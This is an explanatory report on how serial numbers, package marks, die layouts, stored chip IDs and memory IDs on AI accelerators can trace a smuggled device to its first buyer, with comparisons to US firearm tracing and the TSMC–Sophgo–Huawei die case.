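# Identifiers on AI accelerators and servers, and how far they can trace a recovered device to its first buyer

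## What does an identifier need in order to lead to a first buyer?

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA is the largest seller. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China, but smugglers have moved some there anyway. When customs officers or police recover an accelerator somewhere it should not be, they will want to know who first bought it so they can question that buyer.

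A recovered device usually has many identifiers. The chip package carries printed marks, the silicon inside it can hold stored codes, boards and cases have serial numbers, and a working processor reports further values when software queries it. As a rule, none of these identifiers contains a buyer's name. The name is in somebody's sales records, and an identifier helps only to the extent that it points to the right entry. A trace uses an identifier and those records to reconstruct a device's path from its maker to a buyer.

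### The layers of an AI server

The smallest layer is the die, a piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. A factory cuts it from a larger disc called a wafer. One or more dies sit in a package, the housing that connects them to a board. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has two dies, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure, and places for eight memory stacks, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. Each stack is a pile of memory dies made by a separate company, so even one package combines the products of at least two manufacturers, each with its own numbering.

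The package goes onto an accelerator module, a board assembly that plugs into a server. In a typical eight-GPU server, the modules share a baseboard. NVIDIA's *Node Configurations* lists eight modules of the B300, a GPU from the generation before Rubin, on one such board. Other designs group processors differently. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* describes the Vera Rubin "superchip", which puts two GPUs and a general-purpose processor together.

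The chassis is the metal case that encloses the server's boards. The DGX B300, a complete server that NVIDIA sells under its own name, is 44 centimetres high and weighs 168 kilograms in its usual version. NVIDIA lists its contents as eight GPUs, two Intel processors, ten drives, ten network cards and twelve power supplies. A small replaceable module holds the baseboard management controller, a separate computer that administrators use to run the server remotely. The GPU tray and the motherboard tray slide out on rails.

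Servers go into racks, and the largest products are sold by the rack. NVIDIA (2025) defines its DGX GB200 "system" as a whole rack, with 18 compute trays of four GPUs each, nine switch trays that connect the GPUs, and power supply shelves. James, in *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, puts a 40-rack installation at 1,152 GPUs and nearly 20,000 NVIDIA dies, or about 17 per GPU. Many of those dies are in switches, network cards and other processors.

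A server's parts can be separated, so a chassis serial number identifies the GPUs inside only if somebody recorded which modules went into that chassis and nobody has swapped them since. An investigator who finds a loose module starts from different identifiers than one who finds a complete server, and may have to ask a different company.

### How the United States traces firearms

Firearms offer a working example, because the United States already traces them to their first buyers on a large scale. The *Fact Sheet* on the tracing centre run by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) reports nearly 655,000 requests in fiscal year 2025. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) explains that two duties under the Gun Control Act of 1968 make this tracing possible. Manufacturers and importers must mark every gun, and licensed dealers must record every gun they take in or pass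 on, with the date and the other party's name.

A trace begins when police recover a gun and send its markings to the centre. About 30% of guns arrive misidentified, so staff first check the description against reference tables, where they can correct most of the errors. They then search data the centre already has, such as earlier traces, theft reports and the books of dealers who have closed. If nothing matches, they follow the chain of sale. The manufacturer or importer names the wholesaler that received the gun, the wholesaler names the retailer, and the retailer finds the form with the purchaser's details. Each licensee has 24 hours to reply.

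Tracing a gun does not rely on a central register of owners. Congress has barred ATF from spending money to consolidate dealers' records, so the centre has to ask one seller after another, and each answers from its own records. Some large manufacturers and wholesalers let the centre search their electronic records by serial number, but the data stay with the company.

The process usually ends at what ATF calls the first retail purchaser, the first person without a dealer's licence to acquire the gun. It gets there fairly often: ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports a purchaser for 79.8% of the guns that police recovered in the United States in 2023 and submitted. (Police choose which guns to submit, and ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* warns against treating them as a random sample.)

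The trace by itself gives no information about later owners. Among guns that ATF traced to a purchaser in 2022 and 2023, the purchaser was the person found with the gun in only about 13% of cases. In 56% it was someone else, and in the rest the possessor was unknown. Excluding cases with an unknown possessor, the purchaser still had the gun about 19% of the time. A later buyer can appear in the records if the gun passes back through a licensed dealer, but a private resale normally leaves no entry in dealers' books.

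A first purchaser's name is therefore more useful in some cases than in others. ATF (2026) recounts that after the July 2022 shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, the trace identified the gunman himself as the original purchaser, and police arrested him within hours. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, the trace gave agents a lead, a purchaser in a nearby town. They were on their way to interview that purchaser when further intelligence allowed ATF to identify the gunman.

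### Class identifiers and unit identifiers

Guns and servers both carry some marks that identify a single unit and others that many units share. ATF's *§ 478.92 Identification of firearms and armor piercing ammunition by licensed manufacturers*, the federal marking rule, requires an individual serial number and, separately, the calibre and any model name. Thousands of guns share a model and calibre, but a manufacturer should use each serial number on only one gun.

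A class identifier is a mark that many devices share, such as the date code on a chip package, which usually gives the year and week of manufacture or assembly. A unit identifier is meant for one device only, such as the serial number of an accelerator module. An investigator can use a date code to estimate when a part was new and to expose a false claim about its age. The code cannot normally identify a single sale, because the maker may have shipped parts with that code to many customers.

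As an exception, a class identifier can lead to a first buyer if every item that carries it went to one recipient and someone properly recorded the transfer. IANSA (2021), an international network that campaigns against gun violence, gives the example of ammunition. Cartridges carry a lot number at best, but that is enough to trace them if the whole recorded lot went to a single recipient, such as one army. The same would be true of chips if an entire batch went to one customer. Otherwise, a class identifier can still usefully shorten the list of possible buyers, for example to four companies.

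### Five tests for an identifier

In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted common standards for marking and tracing small arms. The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005) calls for marks that are unique, durable and readable without tools, and for records to go with them. Those requirements carry over to AI hardware quite well. Hardware needs one more, resistance to copying, which makes five questions to ask of any identifier:

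1. Is it unique?
2. Does it last?
3. Can someone read it on a dead device?
4. Is it hard to copy?
5. Does a record tie it to a sale?

Whether an identifier is unique depends on how carefully its issuer assigns numbers. The US marking rule forbids a manufacturer to use the same serial number twice, but two manufacturers can still use the same number, so only the combination of maker and serial number is unique. A number copied from a circuit board with no indication of who issued it could match entries in several companies' records or in none.

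To make marks durable, the firearms rules specify both how and where to mark a gun. The US rule sets a minimum depth of 0.003 inch (under a tenth of a millimetre) and puts the serial number on the frame or receiver, the central part of the gun. The UN instrument explains that the mark should be on a component whose destruction would leave the weapon permanently inoperable, so that cutting out the number ruins the gun. The nearest equivalent in an accelerator is the die, since a module with a ruined die is scrap, whereas a reseller can peel a label off a chassis and lose nothing. Damage to a mark usually ends a trace, though not always. Between 2000 and 2021, ATF received 204,387 requests for guns with obliterated serial numbers and traced 28% of them.

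Unlike a gun's serial number, many of a server's identifiers exist only as data and need electricity to be read. A seized accelerator may arrive broken, or without the server that powers and cools it. Even a complete server may not boot. The DGX B300, for example, needs at least three of its twelve power supplies working to boot; with fewer, only the management controller is available. Some identifiers can be read at a glance, while others may require a laboratory. An identifier that can be read only on a healthy machine will be unavailable in some of the cases where investigators most want it.

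An identifier needs to be hard to copy as well as hard to remove. An engraved serial number on a gun resists filing, but that doesn't stop someone from engraving the same number on another gun, and labels are even easier to reproduce. A number copied from a genuine device is arguably worse than a missing one, because it leads the trace to the wrong buyer instead of stopping it. A chip can defend against copying cryptographically, by holding a secret key and proving that it has the key without revealing it. The maker can then issue a device certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to that particular device. The chip must be working to give this proof, whereas a printed serial number can be read even on dead hardware.

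The last test is whether sales records link the identifier to a buyer. If a seller's invoice reads "eight GPUs" and lists no serial numbers, even a perfect serial number won't identify the buyer. Records also have to outlive the companies that made them. The UN instrument asks states to ensure that manufacturing records are kept for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20, and to collect the records of firms that close. ATF used the records of defunct gun dealers to complete 53% of the 7.6 million trace requests it processed between 2000 and 2021.

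### Who counts as the first buyer?

A firearms trace passes through wholesalers and retailers because they hold licences, and the first party without a licence is the first retail purchaser. Nothing comparable separates traders from users in the server business, and several companies can reasonably be called the first buyer of the same accelerator.

Who the first buyer is depends partly on the form in which the chipmaker sells. NVIDIA's complete DGX B300 reaches some customers through resellers such as Exxact, so the first company to pay NVIDIA may be a reseller or distributor that never runs the machine. NVIDIA also supplies the eight-GPU unit alone to companies that build it into their own servers. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes one such server, which carries a Supermicro model number and contains NVIDIA's eight B300 GPUs. The GPU unit and the finished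 server have different makers and different first buyers. A chipmaker might also sell packaged chips to a module maker, which adds another sale before any server exists.

An identifier on a smaller part also leads first to another manufacturer. A memory company normally sells to the accelerator's producer, and a power-supply company may sell to the server builder. The trace then has to continue from that manufacturer to the device's first buyer.

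The company using an accelerator may not have bought it. The trade site Hashrate Index lists the companies around NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems in separate groups: server builders such as Dell and Lenovo, cloud providers such as CoreWeave and Google Cloud, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Mistral AI. A developer that rents computing power from a cloud provider may not appear in any record of a hardware sale. The delivery address can also belong to a landlord rather than the buyer, because customers of NVIDIA's large DGX SuperPOD installations own the hardware but may keep it in a commercial data centre, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*.

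The first buyer can be defined as the first party outside the maker's own production chain to buy the device. The term also needs a label that specifies whether that party is a server builder, a distributor or an end user. Suppose that police recover a single module. The chipmaker's records show a sale to a server builder, the builder's records show that the finished server went to a distributor, and the distributor's records show a sale to a data centre operator. Each of these three buyers is a correct answer. Investigators in a smuggling case are probably most interested in the distributor and the operator, and the chipmaker may know of neither. It might only be able to name a builder that bought thousands of identical modules, and the investigators would then have to take the serial number to that builder.

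## What do the marks on the package and the silicon reveal?

An investigator who has only a loose accelerator module can remove its heat sink and read the marks on the package underneath. This requires at most a magnifier or a barcode scanner, and the module doesn't need power. The marks usually identify the maker and the product, and often give an assembly date and a batch. Some packages also have a code unique to the chip. The die inside also has marks, but reaching them normally destroys the chip.

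### How a package gets its marks

Companies commonly mark packages with a laser. UTAC, which packages and tests chips for other firms, describes its process for car electronics. The factory first engraves an identifier on the substrate, a base that will hold the dies for many packages. As a machine moves each die from the wafer to the substrate, software records both positions together, so the company can look up where on the wafer a given chip came from. The machines that finish the package add their own entries to the record.

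Near the end, a laser writes a two-dimensional code, a small grid of light and dark cells that works like a barcode, on the top or side of each package. Another machine then cuts the packages apart, and from then on the code links each chip to its production history. According to UTAC, a manufacturer can use the code to retrieve the place and date of production, the production lot, the machines involved and the chip's electrical measurements.

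The history can extend to shipments. If a car's control unit fails because of a bad chip, the chip's manufacturer can work out which other chips might have the same defect, and which customer and even which plant received them. That is most of the information needed to trace a chip to its first buyer. But the car industry has strict traceability requirements for safety, and an accelerator maker may keep less detailed records.

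UTAC also notes that a package mark normally stays readable after a chip stops working, whereas the identity stored in a die has to be read electrically from a working chip.

### One marking, line by line

NVIDIA's GPU packages carry printed codes too, but an outsider has to guess at much of their meaning. Intel has published a key for one of its own products. Intel (2020) explains the top marks of the Stratix 10, a family of programmable chips that data centres can use as accelerators:

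| Line | Intel's description | Example or pattern | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company logo | INTEL | The maker |
| 2 | Device family logo | Stratix 10 | A product family |
| 3 | Device name | 1SG280HU1F50E2VGS1 | One version of the product |
| 4 | "Unique Intel ID" | 456789 | Probably also a product version |
| 5 | Country of assembly | US | A country |
| 6 | Date code and lot number | ZYWW1234 | A week and a batch |
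| 6 | Unit-level unique ID | "2DID" | One chip |

Most of these are class identifiers. The long device name in the third line is a part number shared by every chip that Intel sells in that version. Its characters presumably encode options such as size and speed, but a reader would have to look up their meanings elsewhere.

Despite its name, the "Unique Intel ID" on the fourth line is more likely an internal product code than a serial number. Its six digits allow only a million values, and Intel lists a separate unit-level ID further down. This is an inference, and an investigator should ask Intel before relying on it.

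Intel documents the fifth line as the country of assembly, where the die was packaged. The die itself may have been made in another country, so "US" on this line is not evidence of where it was made.

In the last line, Y is the final digit of the year and WW is the working week. A code with 0 for the year and 23 for the week points to early June of either 2020 or 2030, and the product's age will usually show which. The definition doesn't explain the Z, which may well stand for an assembly plant. The remaining digits give the lot. Only the "2DID" identifies the individual unit, and its name suggests either a 2D code or the characters that go with one.

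### When the text disappears

Some makers have been removing the readable lines. Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips that AMD has since bought, told customers in its *FAQ* (2020) that it would remove everything from the tops of chips in several product families except the logo, the 2D code, the country of origin and, optionally, the family name. Xilinx said that this would improve security and the tracing of individual devices. AMD then announced in its *Top Marking Change* (2025) that it would also remove the country of origin from the commercial, industrial and automotive chips.

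Most of the old text, which anyone could read, described a whole class of chips. The 2D code can identify a single chip, but learning anything about that chip requires AMD's data. AMD offers approved users a phone app that scans the code and shows the product's properties, manufacturing origin and assembly details. AMD warns that the app cannot verify chips bought outside its authorised sales channels, which is how a smuggled chip is likely to have been sold.

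A successful scan wouldn't prove that the chip is genuine, because if a counterfeiter copied the 2D code from a real chip, the app could return that chip's details. AMD's *Versal Adaptive SoC Technical Reference Manual* (2026), which covers a newer chip family, lists the package mark alongside two electronic identifiers, and an investigator with a working chip could compare them.

The change probably helps tracing, because a unit code that only the maker can interpret is more useful than a date code that anyone can read, provided the maker answers the request.

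### How many chips share a lot code?

Suppose that the unit code is missing, or that the maker won't look it up, and the investigator has only a lot code. A wafer lot commonly contains up to 25 wafers, so the number of candidates depends mainly on how many dies fit on each. Engineers often estimate this with the formula

$$N \approx \frac{\pi (d/2)^2}{S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, since rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle.

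One example is the Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the area of the 910B's main die as 665.61 square millimetres. For a standard 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 106.2 − 25.8, or about 80 dies, which matches CSIS's estimate. A full lot of 25 wafers therefore holds about 2,000 dies.

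Larger dies mean fewer candidates. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest die a factory can make is roughly 850 square millimetres. At that size, the formula gives 60 dies per wafer and 1,500 per lot.

The formula slightly overestimates how many dies fit on a wafer, because it leaves out the gaps between dies and the wafer's unusable rim. For the original Ascend 910, whose die measures 456 square millimetres, it gives about 124. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, allowed for both the gaps and the rim and calculated 120.

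Defects shrink the list much further. CSIS estimates that when SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes Ascend 910B dies, only about 16 of the 80 on each wafer work fully, which would leave 400 per lot. But a maker can sell a partly faulty chip as a slower model, and CSIS observes that demand for such chips is low for Huawei's but not for NVIDIA's. The number of NVIDIA GPUs that reach customers from one lot is therefore between the number of flawless dies and the theoretical maximum.

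Even a lot of the maximum size, 1,500 GPUs, would greatly narrow the search. According to CSIS, NVIDIA reportedly shipped a million H20s, a GPU aimed at the Chinese market, to China in 2024, and 1,500 would be 0.15% of that. But 1,500 GPUs fill 187 eight-GPU servers, which might all have gone to one cloud provider or been split among dozens of smaller customers.

The calculation also assumes that the code on the package refers to a wafer lot, but it may refer to a batch set by the company that assembles the packages. That company can divide the dies from one wafer lot among several assembly runs, or combine dies from several wafer lots in one run, so a package lot might contain a few hundred chips or many thousands. To trace the printed code to the wafer lot, the investigator needs the kind of record that UTAC keeps when it moves a die from wafer to substrate. Packages with more than one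 large die complicate this further, because the dies may come from different wafer lots.

The package and the die inside it can also differ in age. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei stockpiled finished dies in a "die bank" and drew on it through 2024 and 2025. If a package from that period has an assembly date code, the silicon inside could be much older than that date.

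Packages with different marks can contain identical silicon. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and studies them, compared two versions of a Huawei server processor in *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis*. The two packages had different codes and came from different countries, and their manufacturers used different packaging technologies, but both contained the same dies.

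### Names on the die

An analyst has to open the package to see the die. Chip factories print each layer of a circuit by shining light through a mask, a plate that holds the pattern for that layer. Designers often add text to the pattern, such as a company name, design name, year or revision code. If they later correct a fault, they replace one or more masks and may also change the revision code.

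Every die is made with the same masks, so every die carries the same text. A design name or mask revision therefore can't distinguish one chip from another of the same kind. At best, the revision shows whether a chip came from before or after a particular correction, which can help date it. For example, TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* lists the original Ascend 910 as "Hi1980-RTCV100", which identifies the product rather than the individual chip. The "V100" looks like a version number, though that is a guess.

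An analyst can identify a die without reading any text on it, because the arrangement of its processing cores, memory and connections is distinctive under a microscope. A smuggler cannot alter this layout without ruining the chip, and a counterfeiter would need an advanced chip factory to copy it. However, millions of chips may share the same layout.

### The TSMC die inside Huawei's accelerator

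In 2024 a chip layout led to a buyer even though millions of chips shared it. TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, or manufacturer of chips that other companies design. The United States had extended its export controls in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September of that year.

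*TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, an October 2024 Reuters story published by Prothom Alo, reports that TSMC notified the US government after learning of the discovery. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the die matched chips that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from TSMC. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Reuters could not establish how the die had reached Huawei's product.

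According to Clarke in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, Sophgo said that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, that it complied with US export controls, and that it had given TSMC a detailed report to show that it was not involved. Huawei said that it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules.

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless placed 16 companies, including several in the Sophgo group, under strict licensing requirements. Its notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), lists "a risk of diversion to Huawei" as one reason but contains no accusation that Sophgo delivered these particular dies.

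Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the design Sophgo ordered, and that they probably ended up with Huawei. His estimate appears in BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, another Reuters story, from April 2025. Government officials told CSIS that the number was more than two million. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* states outright that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo.

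### Which die matched Sophgo's order?

Published accounts disagree about this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argues that the dies belonged to the original Ascend 910 of 2019, and that the 910B had "nothing to do with TSMC". On this view, Huawei used intermediaries to get more dies of the old design while SMIC made the new one. CSET also described the 910B as a chip Huawei had redesigned for manufacture in China.

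The physical evidence suggests that TSMC made the 910B's own main die. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reports that TechInsights opened a 910B and clearly assigned its main die to N7HPC, a TSMC process for high-speed chips. The original 910 used a different TSMC process, N7+, and TechInsights measured its compute die at 456 square millimetres, compared with the 666 that CSIS gives for the 910B. Photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* also show two different designs, although the article assumes that SMIC made the larger one.

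Later evidence supports the same conclusion, and an old 910 die would not explain any of it. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that teardowns by TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, a newer accelerator. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed the year before. Patel and colleagues likewise say that the TSMC dies fit both the 910B and the 910C.

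Huawei's product names may have added to the confusion. CSET points out that one model of the first-generation chip is called "Ascend 910 B", with a space, while the second-generation chip is called "Ascend 910B".

SMIC has also made 910B dies, and CSIS has estimated its yield on them. The product name therefore couldn't show which factory made a particular die. TechInsights had to identify the manufacturing process from the physical structure of the silicon before it made sense to ask TSMC whose design it was.

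### Why a design can point to a buyer

A foundry makes each custom chip from the customer's layout, using masks made for that layout. It normally ships the finished wafers to that customer or to a packaging company the customer has chosen. The foundry can therefore compare photographs of an unknown die with the layouts in its files and look up who placed the order. This works without a serial number because every die of that design has the same first buyer, as does every round in an ammunition lot delivered to a single army.

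Nearly three million dies shared the design found in the Ascend dies, but all of them were traceable to one order. A lot code might have narrowed the candidates to about 2,000 dies without showing who bought them.

The trace in this case stopped at the buyer, the chip designer Sophgo. TSMC's files could connect the die to Sophgo's order, but could not show who passed it to Huawei. The named customer may also be buying for someone else. CSIS describes the orders as the work of shell companies acting for Huawei. If so, TSMC's records correctly identified who placed the order but not the company that wanted the chips.

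New US rules put more pressure on foundries to verify what customers say about their orders. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that foundries can no longer rely on the customer's own specifications for a design's performance. The rules took effect on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), and TSMC is halting some advanced orders from China until the customers obtain US export licences. A foundry that has to check what a design can do should find it harder to overlook an AI accelerator ordered under another company's name.

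Outside analysts remain important because a foundry has no reason to search its files until somebody finds its silicon where it should not be. These analysts take some risk. American Affairs reports that China's commerce ministry put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List over the reporting on Huawei's chips.

The same method would help very little with a smuggled NVIDIA GPU. TSMC could recognise the design, and its records would show that the customer was NVIDIA. But NVIDIA sells chips with that layout to server builders, distributors and cloud companies around the world, so the layout can't show which of them bought a particular chip. To find that out, an investigator needs a number unique to that chip.

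## What identity is stored inside the die?

Many processors have a permanent code in the silicon itself, called an electronic chip ID (ECID), which usually records the die's lot, wafer and position on that wafer. No two dies come from the same position on the same wafer, so the code is unique without anyone keeping a running count. SC Magazine describes ECIDs as far from universal but established in complex devices such as processors.

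### How a die gets its code

The maker writes the code at wafer test, before the wafer is cut into dies. A machine called a prober lowers fine needles onto one die at a time, connecting it to a tester that powers it and runs electrical checks. The tester has the lot and wafer numbers because each wafer carries a laser-scribed ID, and the prober supplies the die's column and row.

The tester then writes these values into memory that keeps its contents without power. Makers often use a bank of fuses, tiny elements that an electrical pulse alters permanently. An altered fuse can stand for 1 and an intact one for 0. The tester reads the code back and saves it with the die's test results. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*, an ECID typically also includes the version of the test program, and makers add further bits when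 they test the finished package.

Anyone with the right connection can read the code later. Microchip's *Signature* describes a serial number made of the lot, wafer and coordinates. Ordinary software and external programming tools can read it but not rewrite or erase it. Chips can also have a test port, a set of connections for examining the circuits. The 2013 edition of the main standard for these ports, IEEE 1149.1 (JTAG), set a general format for ECIDs and languages for describing how to program and read them (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017). A maker can presumably follow the standard without telling the public what each bit means.

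### A worked example in 52 bits

The code can be quite short. Suppose a maker names its lots with six characters, each a letter or a digit. That allows 36⁶ = 2,176,782,336 possible names. A 31-bit field holds 2,147,483,648 values, which is slightly too few, so the lot needs 32 bits. Six bits are enough for 64 wafer numbers, and seven bits for each coordinate allow 128 columns and 128 rows. The total is 32 + 6 + 7 + 7 = 52 bits.

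Take a die from lot N7K2Q4, wafer 12, column 5, row 7. Software first turns the lot name into a number by treating it as base 36, with A as 10 and Z as 35, which gives 1,403,416,012. It then puts the four fields end to end:

$$\text{ID} = L \cdot 2^{20} + W \cdot 2^{14} + X \cdot 2^{7} + Y$$

where *L* is the lot, *W* the wafer, *X* the column and *Y* the row. In hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that software normally displays, the result is 53A66DCC30287. Someone who knows the layout can reverse the steps and recover all four values. Someone who doesn't know it has 13 characters with no visible boundaries.

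Real layouts are similar but not identical. Code in a repository of the open-source project QEMU gives the layout for NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which are used in cars, robots and mobile devices. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* gives the layout for one of the company's processors. The table shows how many bits each layout assigns to each field.

| Field | Worked example | NVIDIA Tegra | Texas Instruments |
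|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, vendor and factory | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Lot | 32 | 26 | 24 |
| Wafer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Column and row | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| Reserved | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 52 | 64 | 64 |

The Tegra layout gives the lot name 26 bits, which hold about 67 million values, enough for only five characters (36⁵ is about 60 million). It also has a field for the factory, and a similar field could have shown whether TSMC or SMIC made a given Ascend 910B die.

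Decoding can go wrong even with the maker's own software. In *IWR6843*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, a user reported that two versions of the company's software returned different die IDs for a radar chip. One reading gave lot 9323977, wafer 33, column 23, row 103. Wafer 33 looks suspicious because a lot usually has no more than 25 wafers, although a maker can number wafers however it likes. An investigator should keep both the raw code and the decoded values, and note which software version produced them.

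The raw code may be enough to trace a device, even if nobody can decode it. If a company recorded the code when it sold the device, an exact match will find the entry. Texas Instruments (2023) suggests that customers keep a database of the die IDs in each system they build and check them when the system starts. A server builder that did this would know which dies it shipped in each server. Decoding is most useful when nobody recorded the raw code, because the lot and wafer numbers can still link the die to a batch.

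### From the wafer to the package

Companies sell packages, modules and servers, so someone has to link the die's position on its wafer to the package it went into. UTAC's assembly machines record this link, and the chip industry trade association SEMI has a standard for such records, E142.

An E142 system represents a wafer or packaging substrate as a map with numbered positions. When a machine picks up the die at column 5, row 7 of wafer 12 and places it at the third site on a substrate, the record links those two positions. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, a company that sells such systems, gives much the same description in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*.

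If a smuggler has ground the marks off a package, the ECID can still lead to the package's record. If the chip is dead but its package mark is legible, the mark can lead to the die's wafer and its position on that wafer. The title of another piece by Huntley, *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID*, indicates that tracing a die from its package mark doesn't require an ECID.

Manufacturers want these records mainly to find the causes of faults. Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* gives the example of a batch in which several finished parts fail a voltage test. With die-level records, the manufacturer can check whether the failed parts all came from one wafer, or even from one area of it.

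A second standard, T23, extends the idea from the chip factory to the finished system. SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019, revised 2020) gives suppliers and board makers a common way to refer to an individual device and to pass manufacturing data up and down the supply chain. It accepts both ECIDs and two-dimensional package marks, and it covers packages with several chips. It sets only high-level minimum requirements, and its stated purpose is the analysis of performance and failures. A company could therefore have excellent T23 records of a chip's production and still not know who bought the server that contains it.

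Adoption of E142 has been uneven, partly because the companies that would pay for the records aren't the ones that benefit most. Semiconductor Engineering reports that thin margins made packaging and testing firms reluctant to implement it. Large chip designers have built their own tracking systems, but these are mostly customised and don't usually share data along the whole supply chain. SEMI acknowledges a past unwillingness to share information about devices.

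Nitza Basoco, now at the test-equipment maker Teradyne, told Semiconductor Engineering that a previous employer at first declined to provide an ID that customers could read because it was concerned about sharing internal access and data. The end product's manufacturer insisted, and the chipmaker had to comply if it wanted to sell.

Customers are applying similar pressure elsewhere. Huntley says that packaging firms are losing business because they lack E142 systems. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, says that data centre operators such as Meta and AWS want to pay for traceability because of silent data corruption, in which a faulty processor gives wrong answers without reporting an error. Both work for companies that could profit from this demand, but the incentive they describe is plausible, and it suggests that makers track AI accelerators better than most chips.

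Well-kept die records can also show that a chip had no legitimate first buyer. Basoco describes customers returning faulty chips that turned out to have failed a test somewhere in the supply chain before somebody picked them up and sold them. If an accelerator's ECID matches a die that the maker recorded as scrap, the investigator should ask who was supposed to destroy it.

### Packages with several dies

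An accelerator package can contain many IDs. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU would have ten if each compute die and each memory stack has its own. A complete assembly record would list all ten under one package, so an investigator could find the entry from any one readable ID.

The memory is of a type called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. An industry standards body, JEDEC, defines how HBM must behave so that stacks from different companies work with the same processors. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015) requires each stack to provide an 82-bit identification code. These are the parts that help to identify a stack:

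| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 4 | Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron |
| Manufacturing location | 4 | A code that each manufacturer defines |
| Year | 8 | Years since 2011 |
| Week | 8 | Week of manufacture |
| Serial number | 34 | Unique to the device |

The other 24 bits describe the product, including its capacity and which sections of the memory work. Much of this code has a public meaning, unlike the ECID in a typical processor. For example, a year field of 00000100 (binary for 4) means 2015. An investigator who obtains the code can identify the maker and the week of manufacture without asking anyone. The 34-bit serial number allows about 17 billion values, but only the manufacturer can say where a given stack went.

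TechInsights' *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* found 12 memory dies in one stack from an AMD accelerator. JEDEC requires an ID for the stack and, in case the manufacturer needs more detail, another for each channel, which is a section of the memory that works independently. In JEDEC's example stack, each die holds two channels, so the channel IDs could distinguish the dies.

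Reading the code normally takes a working accelerator. The compute die connects to a test port on each stack and can request the ID at any time without disturbing the memory's contents. The user then needs software that reports the ID. JEDEC defines a separate port that gives the memory manufacturer direct access, but the package designer decides how many of its connections, if any, to extend outside the package.

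The 2015 layout may not apply bit for bit to newer accelerators, which use HBM3 or later generations. Cadence, which sells software for checking chip designs, lists the device ID among HBM3's test functions, so HBM3 still has this function. The exact fields are defined in the standard that matches the memory, such as JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM3) DRAM* (2025).

A memory ID leads first to the memory company, but it can still help find the device's first buyer because the stack stays with the package for life. Cadence points out that nobody can replace HBM once it is in place, and that a faulty stack makes the whole chip useless. If the accelerator's producer recorded the stack's serial number at assembly, that number identifies the package just as well as the compute die's own code does. The stack's manufacturing week can also be used to check the package's printed date, because the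 memory must be made before the package is assembled.

### Can someone copy a stored code?

Semiconductor Engineering warns that ECIDs can be duplicated or tampered with unless the maker protects them. A forger would need a genuine die with blank fuses to copy another accelerator's code into it, and few people can get such a die. Altering an existing code may be easier if the maker left the fuses unlocked, because another pulse can turn a 0 into a 1, but not a 1 into a 0. The easiest method is probably to leave the die unchanged and modify the software to display a different number.

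A physical unclonable function, or PUF, makes copying much harder. It is a circuit that derives an identity from small random differences between chips, so the maker doesn't write a code at all. (SC Magazine uses the term for ECIDs too, but a stored code is a different thing.)

A common kind of PUF uses SRAM, the fast memory found in almost every processor. The two halves of each SRAM cell have the same design, but manufacturing never makes them exactly alike. The slight mismatch usually determines whether the cell settles on 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The pattern across hundreds of cells differs from chip to chip, and the same chip produces nearly the same pattern each time it starts. Reed Hinkel of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that his company's version works in any manufacturing process that includes SRAM.

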